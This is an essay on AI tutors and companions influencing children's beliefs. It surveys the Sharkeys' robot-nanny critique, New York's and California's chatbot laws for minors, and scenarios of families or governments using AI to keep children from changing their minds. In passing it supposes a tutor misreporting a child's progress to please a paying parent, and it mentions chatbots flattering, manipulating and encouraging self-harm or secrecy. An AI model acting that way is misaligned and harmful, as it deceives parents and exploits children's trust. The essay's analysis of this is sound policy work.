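Shared mistakes are also harder to correct. Suppose each of a million families has a one in ten chance of teaching its child that a safe vaccine is dangerous. About 100,000 children will grow up believing this, surrounded by 900,000 who don't. A single tutor teaching all the children, with the same chance of making the mistake, would mislead the same number on average. But it would mislead either all of them or none, and if it misled them all, no child would have a classmate who knew better.

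A choice of tutors would help if the tutors were really different. If twenty equally popular tutors each had a typical pull of 5 points, in unrelated directions, together they would typically move the average by 1.1 points. If their makers had trained them on similar text and copied one another's methods, so that the pulls correlated at 0.5, they would typically move it by 3.6 points. Parents could therefore have plenty of choice while most of the problem remained.

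Letting each family choose which views its tutor encourages would more thoroughly prevent tutors from pushing all children toward the same views. But a tutor that strengthened whatever each family already taught would push children from different families further apart. It might be better for companies to share what they learn about teaching children to read and keep their tutors from pushing any view on obedience. This would be hard because children also pick up views from the stories they learn to read with.

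### Love, money and blame

Nora's father loves her, and he will have to live with the results of how he raises her. If he teaches her to be selfish, she may be selfish towards him when he is eighty. The company that sells her AI tutor will probably lose her as a customer when she leaves school, and by then the people who designed how it behaves may have changed jobs. A government that supplied the tutor might care about her future, but mainly as a taxpayer or a loyal voter.

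Love doesn't guarantee good influence, though. Some parents want a child who will take over the family shop or prove the neighbours wrong, and some who love their children hit them, which Shulman's nanny would never do. Human teachers and nannies also work for money, and few people find their influence sinister because of it. Motives can also be mixed, as when Collins and Collins raise their own children on the software they promote. So the difference in motive is mostly one of degree. A parent's lifelong stake is closer to a difference in kind, because even a weaker tutor's makers needn't care what Nora thinks of them in forty years.

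In some ways a company is easier to hold to account than a parent. A regulator can fine a company and make it correct every copy of its product, while hardly anyone can make a parent change how they talk to their child. But it may be unclear whom to blame. *The crying shame of robot nannies*, an early critique by Sharkey and Sharkey of the University of Sheffield, points out that responsibility could lie with the parents, the manufacturer, the programmers or the scientists who developed the parts. Blaming the robot would be like blaming a knife for a murder. The parents might have a fair excuse if clever design had led them to think that the robot understood their child.

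The Sharkeys describe a British case in which a court sentenced two parents to two years in prison for leaving their 16-month-old home alone about three times, for up to three hours, although the child was not physically harmed. They think neglect would have been difficult to prove if a robot had been watching the child and could have called the parents back within a couple of minutes. Emotional harm would be even harder to prove, because many children have emotional problems however their parents raise them. A slow change in a child's beliefs would presumably be the hardest to prove.

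Legislators could make companies disclose what they reward an AI tutor for, and forbid them from earning more when a child uses it for longer. Parental choice protects children less than one might hope, because the parent is the customer. A tutor rewarded for renewed subscriptions may learn to please Nora's father, perhaps by telling him every Friday that she is doing well, whether or not she is.

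### Someone who loves her in particular

Sharkey and Sharkey worried most about children under five whose parents leave them mainly with a robot. Psychologists think small children need a secure attachment, a trusting bond with someone who notices their signals and responds to what is wrong. A child who cries because she has lost a toy needs something different from one who cries because somebody hurt her. The Sharkeys doubted that a robot could tell the difference, and expected children to form an insecure attachment to it at best.

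They also thought children would bond with robots anyway. In one study they cite, toddlers at a day care centre hugged and touched a small humanoid robot more than they did a teddy bear. In another, more than 60% of children aged seven to fifteen said a simple robot dog had mental states and moral standing.

The Sharkeys looked to Harry Harlow's 1950s experiments on baby monkeys for a hint of what might follow. Harlow raised monkeys with a cloth-covered frame instead of a mother. They clung to it and explored more bravely when it was there, but they grew up rocking back and forth and behaving oddly with other monkeys. In later experiments, monkeys did better with a cloth mother that swung from the ceiling, and better still in the company of dogs.

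In *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won’t Do Much Psychological Damage*, Bryson agreed with much of this but thought serious psychological damage unlikely and warned against exaggerating the threat. Sharkey and Sharkey (2010) replied in *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door* that they had wanted to start a discussion, and placed themselves in the middle ground. They had already accepted that occasional use might do no more harm than a few hours of television.

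Much of their case depended on robots being bad at childcare. They deliberately excluded "super smart machines" from their argument, and one of the most advanced childcare robots they described got out of conversational difficulties by making jokes or dancing. This criticism applies much less to an AI that can ask a child why she is crying and make sense of the answer. That part of the difference between a robot and a parent was one of degree, and better engineering has already reduced it.

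The Sharkeys' complaint about deception is harder to fix with better engineering. They accepted the harmless pretence of a puppet show but objected to luring a child into a false relationship. If Nora takes a robot nanny's proud voice for real pride, as she did her tutor's, she may be wrong about something that probably matters to her more than learning fractions does. Even if the nanny did feel something, it might be saying the same words to a million other children, and the company could replace its personality overnight.

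Rodriguez and Wiblin make a similar distinction when they discuss the supernanny, which could give a child all the fun and education she needed. Parents also want a deep relationship in which the child loves them in particular, though Wiblin adds that this doesn't require playing with her all weekend. Weakening the AI's influence wouldn't give Nora that relationship, so this is a difference in kind. Designers can avoid the deception by making a tutor that says it is a program and doesn't act hurt when she logs off, but that still doesn't give her a real relationship. How much this matters depends on how much of a parent's role the AI takes over, and an hour of fractions tutoring after school needn't take over any of it.

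If the robot were a full-time nanny, Shulman's bonding control would affect Nora's beliefs as well as her affections, since children tend to believe the people they love. If she began calling the robot Daddy, her father could turn the bonding down, and by the end of the week she might want and trust the robot less. A father who was jealous of a human nanny would have no such control, and would have to come home earlier to spend more time with his child.

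## What do current rules forbid an AI to say to a child?

On 28 October 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B, a bill that lists twelve things an AI may not do in conversation with anyone under 18. For instance, it may not claim to be the child's friend or present an opinion as its own. From 1 January 2027, a robot nanny that answered to "Daddy" would probably break this law. Twelve American states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law by July, according to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, but most of these laws are milder than New York's, which prohibits the listed features outright. The law firm Fox Rothschild explains that the milder laws mainly require companies to have a plan for users who mention self-harm and to take reasonable measures against such things as romantic bonds.

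### Who has to obey New York's law

New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), the text Hochul signed, applies to every "covered AI companion". The definition covers any generative AI that people write or talk to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", so it includes ChatGPT and Nora's tutor as well as apps that play a girlfriend or a best friend. Common Sense Media, which helped to develop the bill, wanted it to be this broad. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* argues that children who start with homework and move on to personal matters tend to take the answers as advice from a trusted friend.

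The law exempts customer-service bots, tools for research, technical help or efficiency, and systems that businesses use internally. The first two exemptions apply only if the AI can't respond on other topics. A program that can only check algebra might qualify as technical help, but a tutor that can also answer questions about heaven doesn't. Schools aren't exempt, and parents can't waive the law, so Nora's father may not have the tutor tell her it loves her, even if he thinks she would learn faster.

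A company may offer the barred features only to users it has established are adults. Someone whose age nobody has checked gets the same protection as a child. A company that removed the features for everyone would not need to check ages.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The penalty is up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can also order a company to destroy data it obtained unlawfully and any algorithm trained on that data. The bill as announced in January 2026, in the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*, would also have let users sue and stopped chatbots from using pronouns such as "I". Legislators amended it twice, and the signed text contains neither provision.

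Hochul's office said the rules would apply "in the coming months" (Stanciuc, 2026, *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*). The law's text gives the date as 1 January 2027. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, sued New York in November over two social media laws, not this one.

### What the clauses bar

Some of the twelve clauses would trouble almost nobody. They forbid sexual material and anything that promotes suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse. Others concern the way an AI presents itself and treats the child. With a user under 18, an AI may not:

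- suggest that it is a person or character, real or fictional, who is human, alive or has human emotions
- state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the child, or is an authority figure
- produce anything "framed as" its personal opinions or emotional appeals, even if the child asked for them
- engage in flattery or sycophancy
- bring up the child's feelings, except in direct response to something the child said
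- use personal or health matters that it learned from the child more than twelve hours earlier, or in any previous session
- encourage the child to keep their conversations secret, withdraw from other people or avoid getting help from suitable adults

Several of these prohibitions are broader than they first appear. The first covers fictional characters, so it would stop a reading app from playing a friendly dragon and a history program from playing Abraham Lincoln. The second could stop an AI from introducing itself as Nora's tutor, because a tutor has a professional relationship with a pupil and some authority over her.

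The limit on memory is stricter than a twelve-hour limit. If Nora tells the tutor at breakfast that her dog has died, and starts a new session after school, the tutor is not allowed to mention the dog. But the clause covers only what the AI learned from the user. If her father tells the company about the dog, the clause doesn't stop the tutor from using that information. The tutor could also use anything he tells the company about what she is afraid of and what makes her feel guilty.

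Another clause forbids deceiving children about the AI's "mechanical and non-sentient nature". It protects even "credulous and unthinking minors", so a company can't defend itself by arguing that a sensible child would have known better. Few rules are written for someone who doesn't yet have adult judgment. The attorney general can add features to the list if they simulate companionship or deceive children.

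The tutor that ended Nora's hitting in three days would have to stop sounding proud, because that suggests a human emotion, and it might have to give up its months of recordings. It could keep its timing and choice of words, as long as the praise didn't amount to flattery.

### "Is there a God?"

Suppose Nora is seven and asks the tutor whether there is a God. The tutor may not answer "I believe there is", because that presents a personal opinion. It also may not say that it would be sad if she stopped believing, or that she should accept its answer because it is her teacher. It may not flatter her by saying that only clever children see through religion, or suggest that she hide the conversation from her parents.

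None of the twelve clauses bars the answer "Yes, there is a God" or "No, there isn't". A company could have its tutor give either one to every seven-year-old in the state without mentioning those who disagree. Yet the law forbids "I believe there is, but your grandfather doesn't", which is odd because that answer leaves a child much more room to make up her own mind.

The attorney general might argue that any claim about God is an opinion, whatever words the tutor uses. The phrase "framed as" makes that argument difficult, because it refers to how the AI presents a statement, not what sort of statement it is. But Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection and AI, says several of the categories are broadly worded or undefined. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, quotes her asking "where ordinary conversational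 responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

A cautious company will probably have its tutor say that Christians, Muslims and Jews believe in God and that other people don't, because that is the safest answer when each mistake could cost $25,000. The law could therefore lead many tutors to give the even-handed reply that Clayton's argument supports, although the law doesn't require it and the legislators never debated the argument. Franklin-Hall's worry about what children learn from ten years of such replies would then apply to a whole state.

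### "Was slavery wrong?"

The tutor may tell Nora that slavery was wrong, but it may not say that it thinks so. The program that plays Lincoln could not say "I have always hated slavery", because it would be posing as a human and presenting his opinion as its own.

A tutor could also teach that slavery did the enslaved little harm and comply with all twelve clauses, provided it did so without emotion or flattery. The attorney general's power to ban more features that deceive children might cover some false claims about history, but using it to decide which moral claims a child may hear would require a very broad reading.

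A clause on opinions also can't replace a rule on moral teaching. If officials treated every moral judgment as an opinion, the tutor could only report that nearly everyone now thinks slavery was wrong, and a child might reasonably conclude that slavery would be fine if most people changed their minds. If they treated no moral judgment as an opinion, the tutor could teach any creed as long as it left out the words "I think". New York's law doesn't use Clayton's distinction between justice and comprehensive views, and anyone who applied it would have to decide whether the morality of eating meat is a matter of justice or part of a comprehensive view.

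### "Are you my friend?"

The law leaves the tutor almost no choice in how to answer this question. "Yes" is illegal because it claims a personal relationship. The tutor could say that it is a computer program, that it can't be her friend, and that it can help her with her reading, but not that it loves their talks.

The rest of the conversation is harder. A child who asks this may be lonely, and a kind adult would wonder why she was asking. If Nora told the tutor last week that her best friend had moved away, the tutor is not allowed to use that now. If it asks whether she feels lonely, the company could not be sure that this counts as a direct response to her question. The tutor could safely suggest that she talk to her father.

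These clauses deal quite well with the false relationship the Sharkeys objected to. They also protect Nora's beliefs a little, by giving her less reason to grow fond of the tutor. But she may still trust it about God because it has been right about so much else.

Research on adults suggests that New York's law doesn't restrict the more powerful methods of persuasion. It restricts the use of personal information, which added little to an AI's persuasiveness in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, but not arguing with facts or sending the replies most likely to persuade, which added much more. Years of knowledge about one child may well be more useful to a persuader than a short profile of an adult, so the memory clause could still be worth having. But if a company had measured which of four hundred answers about heaven worked best on seven-year-olds, it could keep using that answer.

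### California's version

California's law is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after talking to ChatGPT. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and its main requirements take effect on 1 July 2027. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, supported the law (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

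SB 1119 builds on a 2025 law that already made companies tell children they were talking to an AI and remind them to take breaks, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), now requires "reasonable measures" to stop a companion chatbot from doing things such as telling a child that it is conscious or has emotions, simulating romantic interest, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or helping the child hide how much she uses it.

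California's list doesn't mention opinions. The two laws would treat some possible answers differently:

| What the AI tells a child | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| "There is a God." | No clause against it | No clause against it |
| "I believe there is a God." | Barred | No clause against it |
| "Slavery was wrong." | No clause against it | No clause against it |
| "Slavery did little harm." | No clause against it | No clause against it |
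| "I'm your friend." | Barred | Unclear |
| "I know you better than anyone does." | Barred | Barred |
| "What a brilliant question!" | Possibly barred | Barred only if excessive |

California's law gives parents more control. It turns off a chatbot's memory of past conversations by default and limits a child to one hour at a time and two hours a day, but a parent can change all of these settings. Nora's father could therefore let the tutor remember the dog, but he couldn't have it claim to miss the dog. A child who suffers actual harm can also sue, and large companies will have to pay for independent audits from 2029.

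One part of the law comes close to banning manipulation. It defines a "dark pattern" as a design choice that substantially subverts or impairs "user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice", which is a fairly good rough definition of manipulation. But it forbids dark patterns only in the design of the safety features and controls. The ban stops a company from tricking a child into leaving the time limit off, but it doesn't cover what the chatbot says to her.

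The law also requires companies to assess, before they release a chatbot, the risk that it will cause children physical or financial harm, severe emotional harm, serious invasions of privacy or illegal discrimination. These harms do not include a child coming to hold a religion that she and her parents would once have rejected.

### Europe, the United Nations and China

The European Union's AI Act has a broader ban, in force since February 2025, on AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to their age, if this materially distorts their behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a toy that rewards children for taking ever bigger physical risks. The ban would also cover an AI companion that used a child's fear of being left alone to keep her up all night. It would rarely cover an answer about God,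 because a changed belief is not in itself distorted behaviour, and an inspector would struggle to show that it did significant harm.

The UN's General Comment 25 has no such threshold. It says that automated systems should not influence children's behaviour or emotions, which, taken literally, would cover all three of Nora's questions. For example, she may cry if the tutor says it isn't her friend, or come back tomorrow if it says it is. The document is guidance for governments, so companies are not directly bound by it.

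China regulates what AI says about values. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", so a Chinese company has to judge its answers to moral and political questions by an official standard. New York's law leaves companies free to have their AI say that there is a God or that there isn't. China's approach prevents one firm from choosing the values of a generation, but it gives that power to the government. The 2023 measures also require services to keep children from becoming dependent on them. In December 2025 China's internet regulator published draft rules on AI that imitates human personality, which would require a guardian's consent before a service could offer a child emotional companionship.

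### What companies tell their own models

The companies that build the most widely used models have published principles that cover some of the same issues. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave, forbids them to steer users towards an agenda of their own, whether by psychological manipulation or by omitting relevant facts. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. These put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals, encourage offline relationships, and ask the model to treat a teenager neither as a small child nor as an adult.

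Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, forbids influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses a person's reasoning. It also suggests that something has probably gone wrong if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling people how it is influencing them. Anthropic requires users of its own app to be adults, but other companies use its models in products for younger people. The constitution tells Claude to adjust its behavior when it seems to be talking to a child.

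The constitution comes closer than any of the laws to addressing Nora's first two questions. By default, Claude isn't supposed to volunteer its own view on questions where reasonable people disagree because their values differ, but it also isn't supposed to create false balance. On that basis, Claude would describe several views to a child who asked about God, but would tell a child who asked about slavery that it was wrong.

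These principles have two weaknesses as protection for children. First, a company can rewrite them at any time, and a firm that sells an AI tutor may give the underlying model extra instructions that parents never see. Second, the ban on bypassing someone's reasoning is hard to apply to four-year-olds, who can't yet reason much. Asking whether the AI would be willing to disclose its method works better for them, because Nora's father can judge the method even when she can't.

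### The case against New York's law

The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from a lobby group for New York employers, makes the fullest case against the bill. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* dates the memo to 9 May, so some of its complaints concern provisions that legislators later dropped, but others still apply. The Business Council says the bill would stop an AI tutor from telling a pupil, "I think you did a great job on that answer." It fears that companies will withdraw such tools, and that this will hurt poorer families most, because they use them in place of private tutors.

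That sentence is easy to fix. "You got it right, and you showed every step" gives the pupil more information and doesn't express the tutor's opinion. But some of the millions of sentences a model produces each day will include "I think". If a thousand pupils each received one such sentence, and each sentence counted as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $25 million, and a small company might well decide not to sell to New Yorkers.

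The limit on memory is a more serious problem for tutors, which are useful largely because they adapt to one child over many sessions. If "matters personal to the user" includes the fact that Nora mixes up numerators and denominators, the tutor would have to relearn this every afternoon. If a boy told the tutor in September that he was dyslexic, that would certainly be health information, so by October the tutor couldn't use what he said to choose easier print. His school could solve this by telling the company instead, but a family using the tutor at home might not know to do so.

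Assemblyman Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill with Gonzalez, answered some of these points on the floor. Citizen Portal's *Assembly approves child‑safety AI bill, restricting certain chatbot features for minors* (2026), an AI-written summary of the debate, reports that he said companies that can't make chatbots safe for children shouldn't offer them to children. This is a fair reply about chatbots that encourage self-harm, but it is less convincing about a tutor that remembers a boy's dyslexia, because nobody has shown that remembering it is unsafe.

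The Business Council also finds the rules on age contradictory. The law defines a protected child as someone the company actually knows to be under 18, but it also makes the company check any user's age before offering them a barred feature. Fox Rothschild concludes that, despite this definition, companies will in effect have to check ages. That means collecting sensitive information about adults as well as children. To address this, the law requires companies to offer more than one method, including one that either doesn't need a government ID or keeps the user anonymous, and to delete the information straight afterwards unless another law requires them to keep it.

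Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, prefers a different system. Parents would mark a phone or tablet as a child's when they set it up, and the device would pass this on to every app and website. Adults would not have to prove their age. But children often use their parents' devices, and the parents who most need to mark a device may be the least likely to do so. California has chosen a similar system, in which a device's operating system or app store supplies the user's age bracket. A company there can also avoid determining users' ages by giving everyone most of the protections meant for children.

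Free speech could be the hardest objection to answer. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children, and held that states have no general power to decide which ideas children may encounter. In 2025 the Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. That ruling helps New York defend its clause on sexual material, but perhaps not its clause on opinions.

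NetChoice's lawsuits show which arguments a challenger might use. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, complains that the state's warning labels for social media would force companies to deliver its message. *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026) describes a challenge to limits on personalised feeds and overnight alerts for children. New York could reply that S9051B regulates product design, as its phrase "design features" suggests. It could add that the clause on opinions is neutral, since it forbids both "I believe in God" and "I don't believe in God". A law requiring tutors to teach one of the two would be much harder to defend, which may be partly why American legislators have kept to regulating relationships and presentation.

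Critics also think that children will lose help they now get. Ambrose advises legislators against blaming sycophancy for every harm and against setting time limits, and would leave more of these choices to parents. The Business Council points out that a mental health tool could no longer ask a child, "How are you feeling?" A child who would never raise the subject herself might answer if asked.

One reply is the case Hochul raised at the signing, where she read from a letter by the mother of a 16-year-old who had told a chatbot, but not his parents, that he wanted to die. According to LaCasse, she said that the chatbot had been "actively encouraging him". The case supports forbidding an AI to encourage self-harm or secrecy, as both states do, but it is only weak evidence against letting an AI ask a withdrawn child how she is and then help her tell an adult. California's law allows that, as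 long as the chatbot doesn't encourage her to depend on it for comfort.

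## Could parents or governments use AI to keep children from changing their minds?

Legislators in New York and California mostly treated parents as children's protectors against chatbots. But parents can also use chatbots to shield children from other people's ideas. Suppose Nora's church is losing its young people. It offers every family an AI tutor that never raises doubts about the faith, reads every message she receives, and prepares answers to a sceptical friend's questions before the friend can ask them. New York's law would do little to prevent this unless the tutor encouraged her to avoid other people.

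### The same church in a thousand years

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, has sketched how such families could keep their beliefs unchanged until the year 3000, though he isn't confident that they will. He assumes that the world avoids worse outcomes, such as AIs taking over or someone using them to become a dictator, and that governments tax AI companies and give people enough to live on. He also assumes that there is no central policy on how far AIs may help people shut out opposing views, only compromises like today's, which let American parents teach their children at home.

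In this world, other people's AIs become more dangerous to a child's beliefs. An AI can try out thousands of versions of a song or slogan and keep whichever spreads, so ideas change faster. Fringe groups now struggle to hold their members' attention, partly because they have few good writers. AI could give them as many as they liked, and a teenager could spend every evening watching one group's excellent comedies. Personal manipulation also gets cheaper. At present, a swindler has reason to spend months studying only very rich targets. Once an AI can do the studying for a few pence, swindlers can profitably target anyone. A boy who flirts with Nora when she is sixteen may be following a plan an AI drew up for him.

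AI also makes it easier to isolate children. Today, parents who want to keep the outside world out have to check every book, find different textbooks and live near families who agree with them. Their children may also grow up without the qualifications or contacts they need to earn a living. An AI could write ten thousand novels that suit the church and are as gripping as anything in a bookshop. It could teach calculus to university level without ever mentioning evolution. And if nobody needs to work, Nora wouldn't have to give up a career to stay.

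The elders might also live indefinitely. In Forethought's summary of his paper, MacAskill says that death naturally limits how long any set of values can last, and technology may remove that limit. He adds that people may one day be able to edit their own minds, so a zealot could choose to be permanently certain of a religion. Nora might gladly do this as an adult if her tutor had taught her that doubt was the worst thing that could happen to her.

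Shlegeris imagines a pastor who asks an AI how AI will affect the congregation. It replies that families who use AI to defend their faith will mostly keep it and that the others will mostly lose it. The pastor asks how to use AI to defend the faith, and the AI gives good advice. Shlegeris thinks most people care more about keeping their particular beliefs than about believing what they would if they were wiser and better informed, though many of his friends expect people to want the latter. He thinks people would switch to a different AI if a superintelligent one told them that their religion was unfounded.

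In the second part of 80,000 Hours' interview with Carl Shulman, Rob Wiblin says he suspects that only a minority of people would want to close themselves off from anything that might change their views. Most people he knows would find that very creepy, he says. But they may feel differently about their children, and might well filter a child's phone even if they would never filter their own.

### An excuse for the filter

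Most proposed versions of a right against manipulation wouldn't cover the church's tutor. Nora's parents sincerely believe what it teaches, so on Noggle's account they aren't manipulating her. Leaving out evolution isn't a lie either. A ban that applied only to outsiders, such as advertisers and foreign governments, wouldn't cover the tutor because it works for her parents.

The ban could even give parents a justification for blocking a website or a friend's chatbot. If the law recognised a child's right not to have her beliefs changed by superhuman persuasion, parents could say they were enforcing it. They might be sincere, since the filter that keeps out a cult's recruiting program may also keep out a biology lesson. An official who objected would have to show that the blocked material was harmless, and the parents could answer that really skilful persuasion always looks harmless.

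This excuse gets weaker as the ban works better. If nearly all outside AIs obeyed the ban, they would pose little danger to Nora, and her parents would have less reason to cut her off. The worst case is probably a ban that many governments sign and few enforce, because everyone would then agree that superhuman persuasion is a terrible threat to children, but each family would have to keep it out alone.

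### Ten generations

Suppose nobody joins a church and 20% of each generation leave. Its share of the country's population falls to 80% of the original after one generation, 64% after two, and about 11% after ten. If AI tutors cut the rate of leaving to 1%, the church still has about 90% of its original share after ten generations. By the year 3000, which is about 39 generations away at 25 years each, it would still have about 68%, compared with about a six-thousandth if 20% had kept leaving.

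I made up these rates, and the calculation leaves out a lot, most importantly family size. If every couple in the church raised four children, its membership would double each generation, not counting those who leave. Even if 20% left each generation, the church would have 110 times as many members after ten generations, so a church with large families doesn't need AI to survive.

The calculation also leaves out converts and people who come back, and it assumes that the rate never changes. The people with the strongest doubts probably leave first, which could make the next generation less likely to leave. A group can also keep its members while its beliefs change. A church could keep 99% of its children for three centuries and end up teaching what its founders would have called heresy, although that would be less likely if the founders' AI were still giving the lessons.

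For a child, the rate of leaving matters more than its cumulative effect. Out of every thousand children in each church, 200 leave the first and 10 leave the second. Some of the 190 more who stay in the second church may do so because it is a kinder place to grow up, but we can't distinguish them in the figures from children who never had a real chance to consider leaving.

### Would an honest AI get through?

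Several readers doubted Shlegeris's scenario. One expected that almost everyone would eventually talk to an honest AI that cared about them, either from curiosity or by accident, and that this AI would only need to persuade them to stay in touch until they had talked everything through. The reader also doubted that anyone would sell a chatbot that stopped its users from ever talking to an honest one.

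Shlegeris answered that an honest AI and a swindler's AI look much the same to the family. Both are strangers who are extremely good at changing Nora's mind, so her parents could reasonably have their own AI monitor the conversation. He seems right, and his case is stronger for a young child, who doesn't choose which AIs she talks to. A fifteen-year-old might borrow a friend's phone, but by then her tutor would have had ten years to make her uninterested in what she might hear on it.

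Another reader thought the developers' own rules would stop an AI from withholding information from people. OpenAI's rules do forbid its models to leave out relevant facts to pursue their own agenda, but here the agenda is the parents'. A third reader thought those rules would let a community's leaders write the instructions for every member's chatbot, including instructions to withhold information. This reader didn't think that was obviously bad, since it would be strange for a private company to decide which beliefs people may protect. Shlegeris added that companies compete, so parents could switch to a more obliging one.

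A government could overrule the companies and require every AI to expose its users to opposing views. Shlegeris accepts that this might happen, but he thinks it would be illiberal for a central authority to decide how people must reflect on their beliefs. This objection is strong for adults but weaker for children. If the government doesn't decide how Nora reflects on her beliefs, her parents will, and she hasn't agreed to let either of them do so.

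Wei Dai suggested a way round the disagreement. People might first work out what good philosophical reasoning consists of, as they have largely done for mathematics, and then build AIs that help everyone reason well and catch their mistakes. Such an AI would point out to Nora when an argument for or against God's existence didn't follow, and warn her when someone was exploiting a weakness in her thinking, but it wouldn't tell her whether God exists. If nearly everyone accepted the method, no government would have to impose it. Dai wants AI development to pause, probably for decades, to leave time for this work.

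Shlegeris doubted that people would accept the method. Many would first check whether it undermined their religion, and would reject it if it did. Talking them out of that would take forms of persuasion that could just as easily talk them into anything else. Dai replied that the method might not threaten a cherished belief until after much more computation, so people might adopt it before they knew where it led. Parents who found out later might feel tricked.

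Even a cautious version would be useful to a child, since a tutor doesn't need a complete theory of philosophy to teach her to spot a circular argument. Her church might start to object, however, if she found one in a sermon.

### Mistakes that voters can't see

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib are more optimistic. They defend markets and democracy as the best way to run even the distant future, mainly because these institutions don't require anyone to know the right answer in advance. Voters who couldn't design a good policy themselves can still notice that things are going badly and vote the government out, and the next government can reverse what the last one did.

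Elections should work fairly well as a check on some parts of an upbringing. If a state's AI tutor taught reading badly or made children miserable, parents would notice and could vote against the government. Elections work less well for beliefs, because the people who would have to notice a mistaken belief may be the ones who learned it. For example, adults who learned from a tutor that their party is never wrong won't vote against the party for teaching them that.

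Goldstein and Salib also respond to the fear that communities will shut out unwelcome moral truths. They argue that isolation can last only if it doesn't put a community at a disadvantage. A visionary who goes into the desert to keep his ideas pure may die there, and his ideas with him. But Shlegeris assumes that everyone receives an income, which removes much of this disadvantage. Goldstein and Salib themselves expect voters to demand large payments to ordinary people if AI takes their jobs. Those payments are a good idea for other reasons, but they would also help isolated communities survive.

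They also doubt that values could become locked in across the whole world. The usual argument for lock-in requires a single institution with unchallenged military and economic power. No such institution has ever existed, and elections and the separation of powers help prevent one. This is a good reply about the world as a whole, but a small child already lives under something close to a dominant institution. Nora's parents control where she lives, what she eats and, for the most part, whom she meets. A country could have free elections and a hundred rival churches, and each church could still keep its own children from hearing about the others.

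Goldstein and Salib's case doesn't depend on moral progress, because they think markets and elections serve people's preferences even if those preferences never improve. By that measure, a girl whose tutor had taught her to want only the life she already had would be doing very well. They concede that locked-in values are more worrying if a good life depends on more than getting what you want. A good life surely does depend on more than that for someone whose wants were designed by another person.

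One of their worries about AI voting also applies to families. If AIs could vote, anyone with enough computers could manufacture voters who shared their politics. They say human parents can't do this because children are expensive and parents have little control over the details of a child's political views. A good enough tutor would give parents more of that control. In the example of the church with large families, cutting the rate of leaving from 20% to 1% makes the church about eight times as large after ten generations as it would otherwise have been, and its members can all vote. Shlegeris thinks countries might respond by limiting the vote to people who were alive when the great changes in AI came. But if ageing had ended, the original members of closed communities could remain an important voting bloc for ever.

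### Governments that choose loyalty

Shulman's best guess is that AI will greatly improve what people know and bring most of them to agree about facts. He notes that hardly anyone wants material openly labelled as propaganda. The Soviet party's newspaper was called *Pravda*, which means "truth". But he thinks people might accept an AI that treated their creed as certain and reasoned normally about everything else, such as whether a tap will work. AI would also make up for such a creed's shortage of talented defenders. Very few scientists will argue that the Earth is only a few thousand years old, but an AI could produce any number of polished arguments for it.

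He is more worried about governments that already manage what their people believe. In his example, Iran's ruling clerics see clear evidence that some AIs weaken their users' faith and others strengthen it, so they require the second kind and use it themselves. A ruling party elsewhere might score its citizens' loyalty and set an AI to maximize the score. Officials would then compete to seem the most devoted, which could make the system more extreme than anyone planned.

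A government that wanted to keep people from changing their minds would naturally start with children, some of whom would later run the country. Shulman recalls that Mikhail Gorbachev rose to the top of the Soviet system while thinking that much of it was terrible, and was unwilling to hold it together by force. Gorbachev had gone to Soviet schools, but if every pupil had had an AI tutor that noticed private doubts at age twelve and patiently talked the child out of them, a leader like him would have been much less likely.

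Nobody has shown that an AI can keep children from changing their minds. But China's new textbooks shifted students' opinions without adapting to individual students, so an AI tutor that does adapt might shift them more.

### Grok in El Salvador

El Salvador has gone further than most countries in choosing one company's AI for its schools. In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI agreed to bring its model Grok to more than 5,000 public schools and over a million pupils within two years (xAI, 2025). The company promised tutoring that follows the national curriculum and adapts to each child. It didn't say what answers Grok would give pupils about politics, religion, or right and wrong.

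Dinero's *El Salvador y xAI lanzan el primer modelo educativo del mundo* reports that El Salvador and xAI described Grok as putting objectivity and truth first, and said they would create rules for auditing it and keeping it safe. One reason to want those audits soon is that French authorities were investigating Grok over claims denying what happened at Auschwitz, according to The Tico Times' *Bukele and Elon Musk Bring Grok AI to El Salvador Public Schools* (2025). Presumably no Salvadoran official wanted children to hear such claims, so a government that picks an AI tutor can pass on the mistakes of the tutor's maker as well as its own opinions.

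Grok's own opinions matter too. President Nayib Bukele, who brought Grok to schools, is popular for his campaign against gangs, but human rights groups criticise it. If a girl asks Grok whether the police were right to arrest her uncle, she is asking about Bukele's record. Grok might give her a fair answer, but her parents would find it hard to check what it was telling a million other children.

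The published results concern other subjects. In September 2026 Bukele announced that pupils in a pilot programme with AI tutors had scored about the same as the 2022 averages for Germany and Sweden (Minero, 2026, *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel*). The 1,198 pupils, from 171 schools, took a version of PISA, the international comparison of 15-year-olds. Bukele plans to extend the programme to every public school within 18 months.

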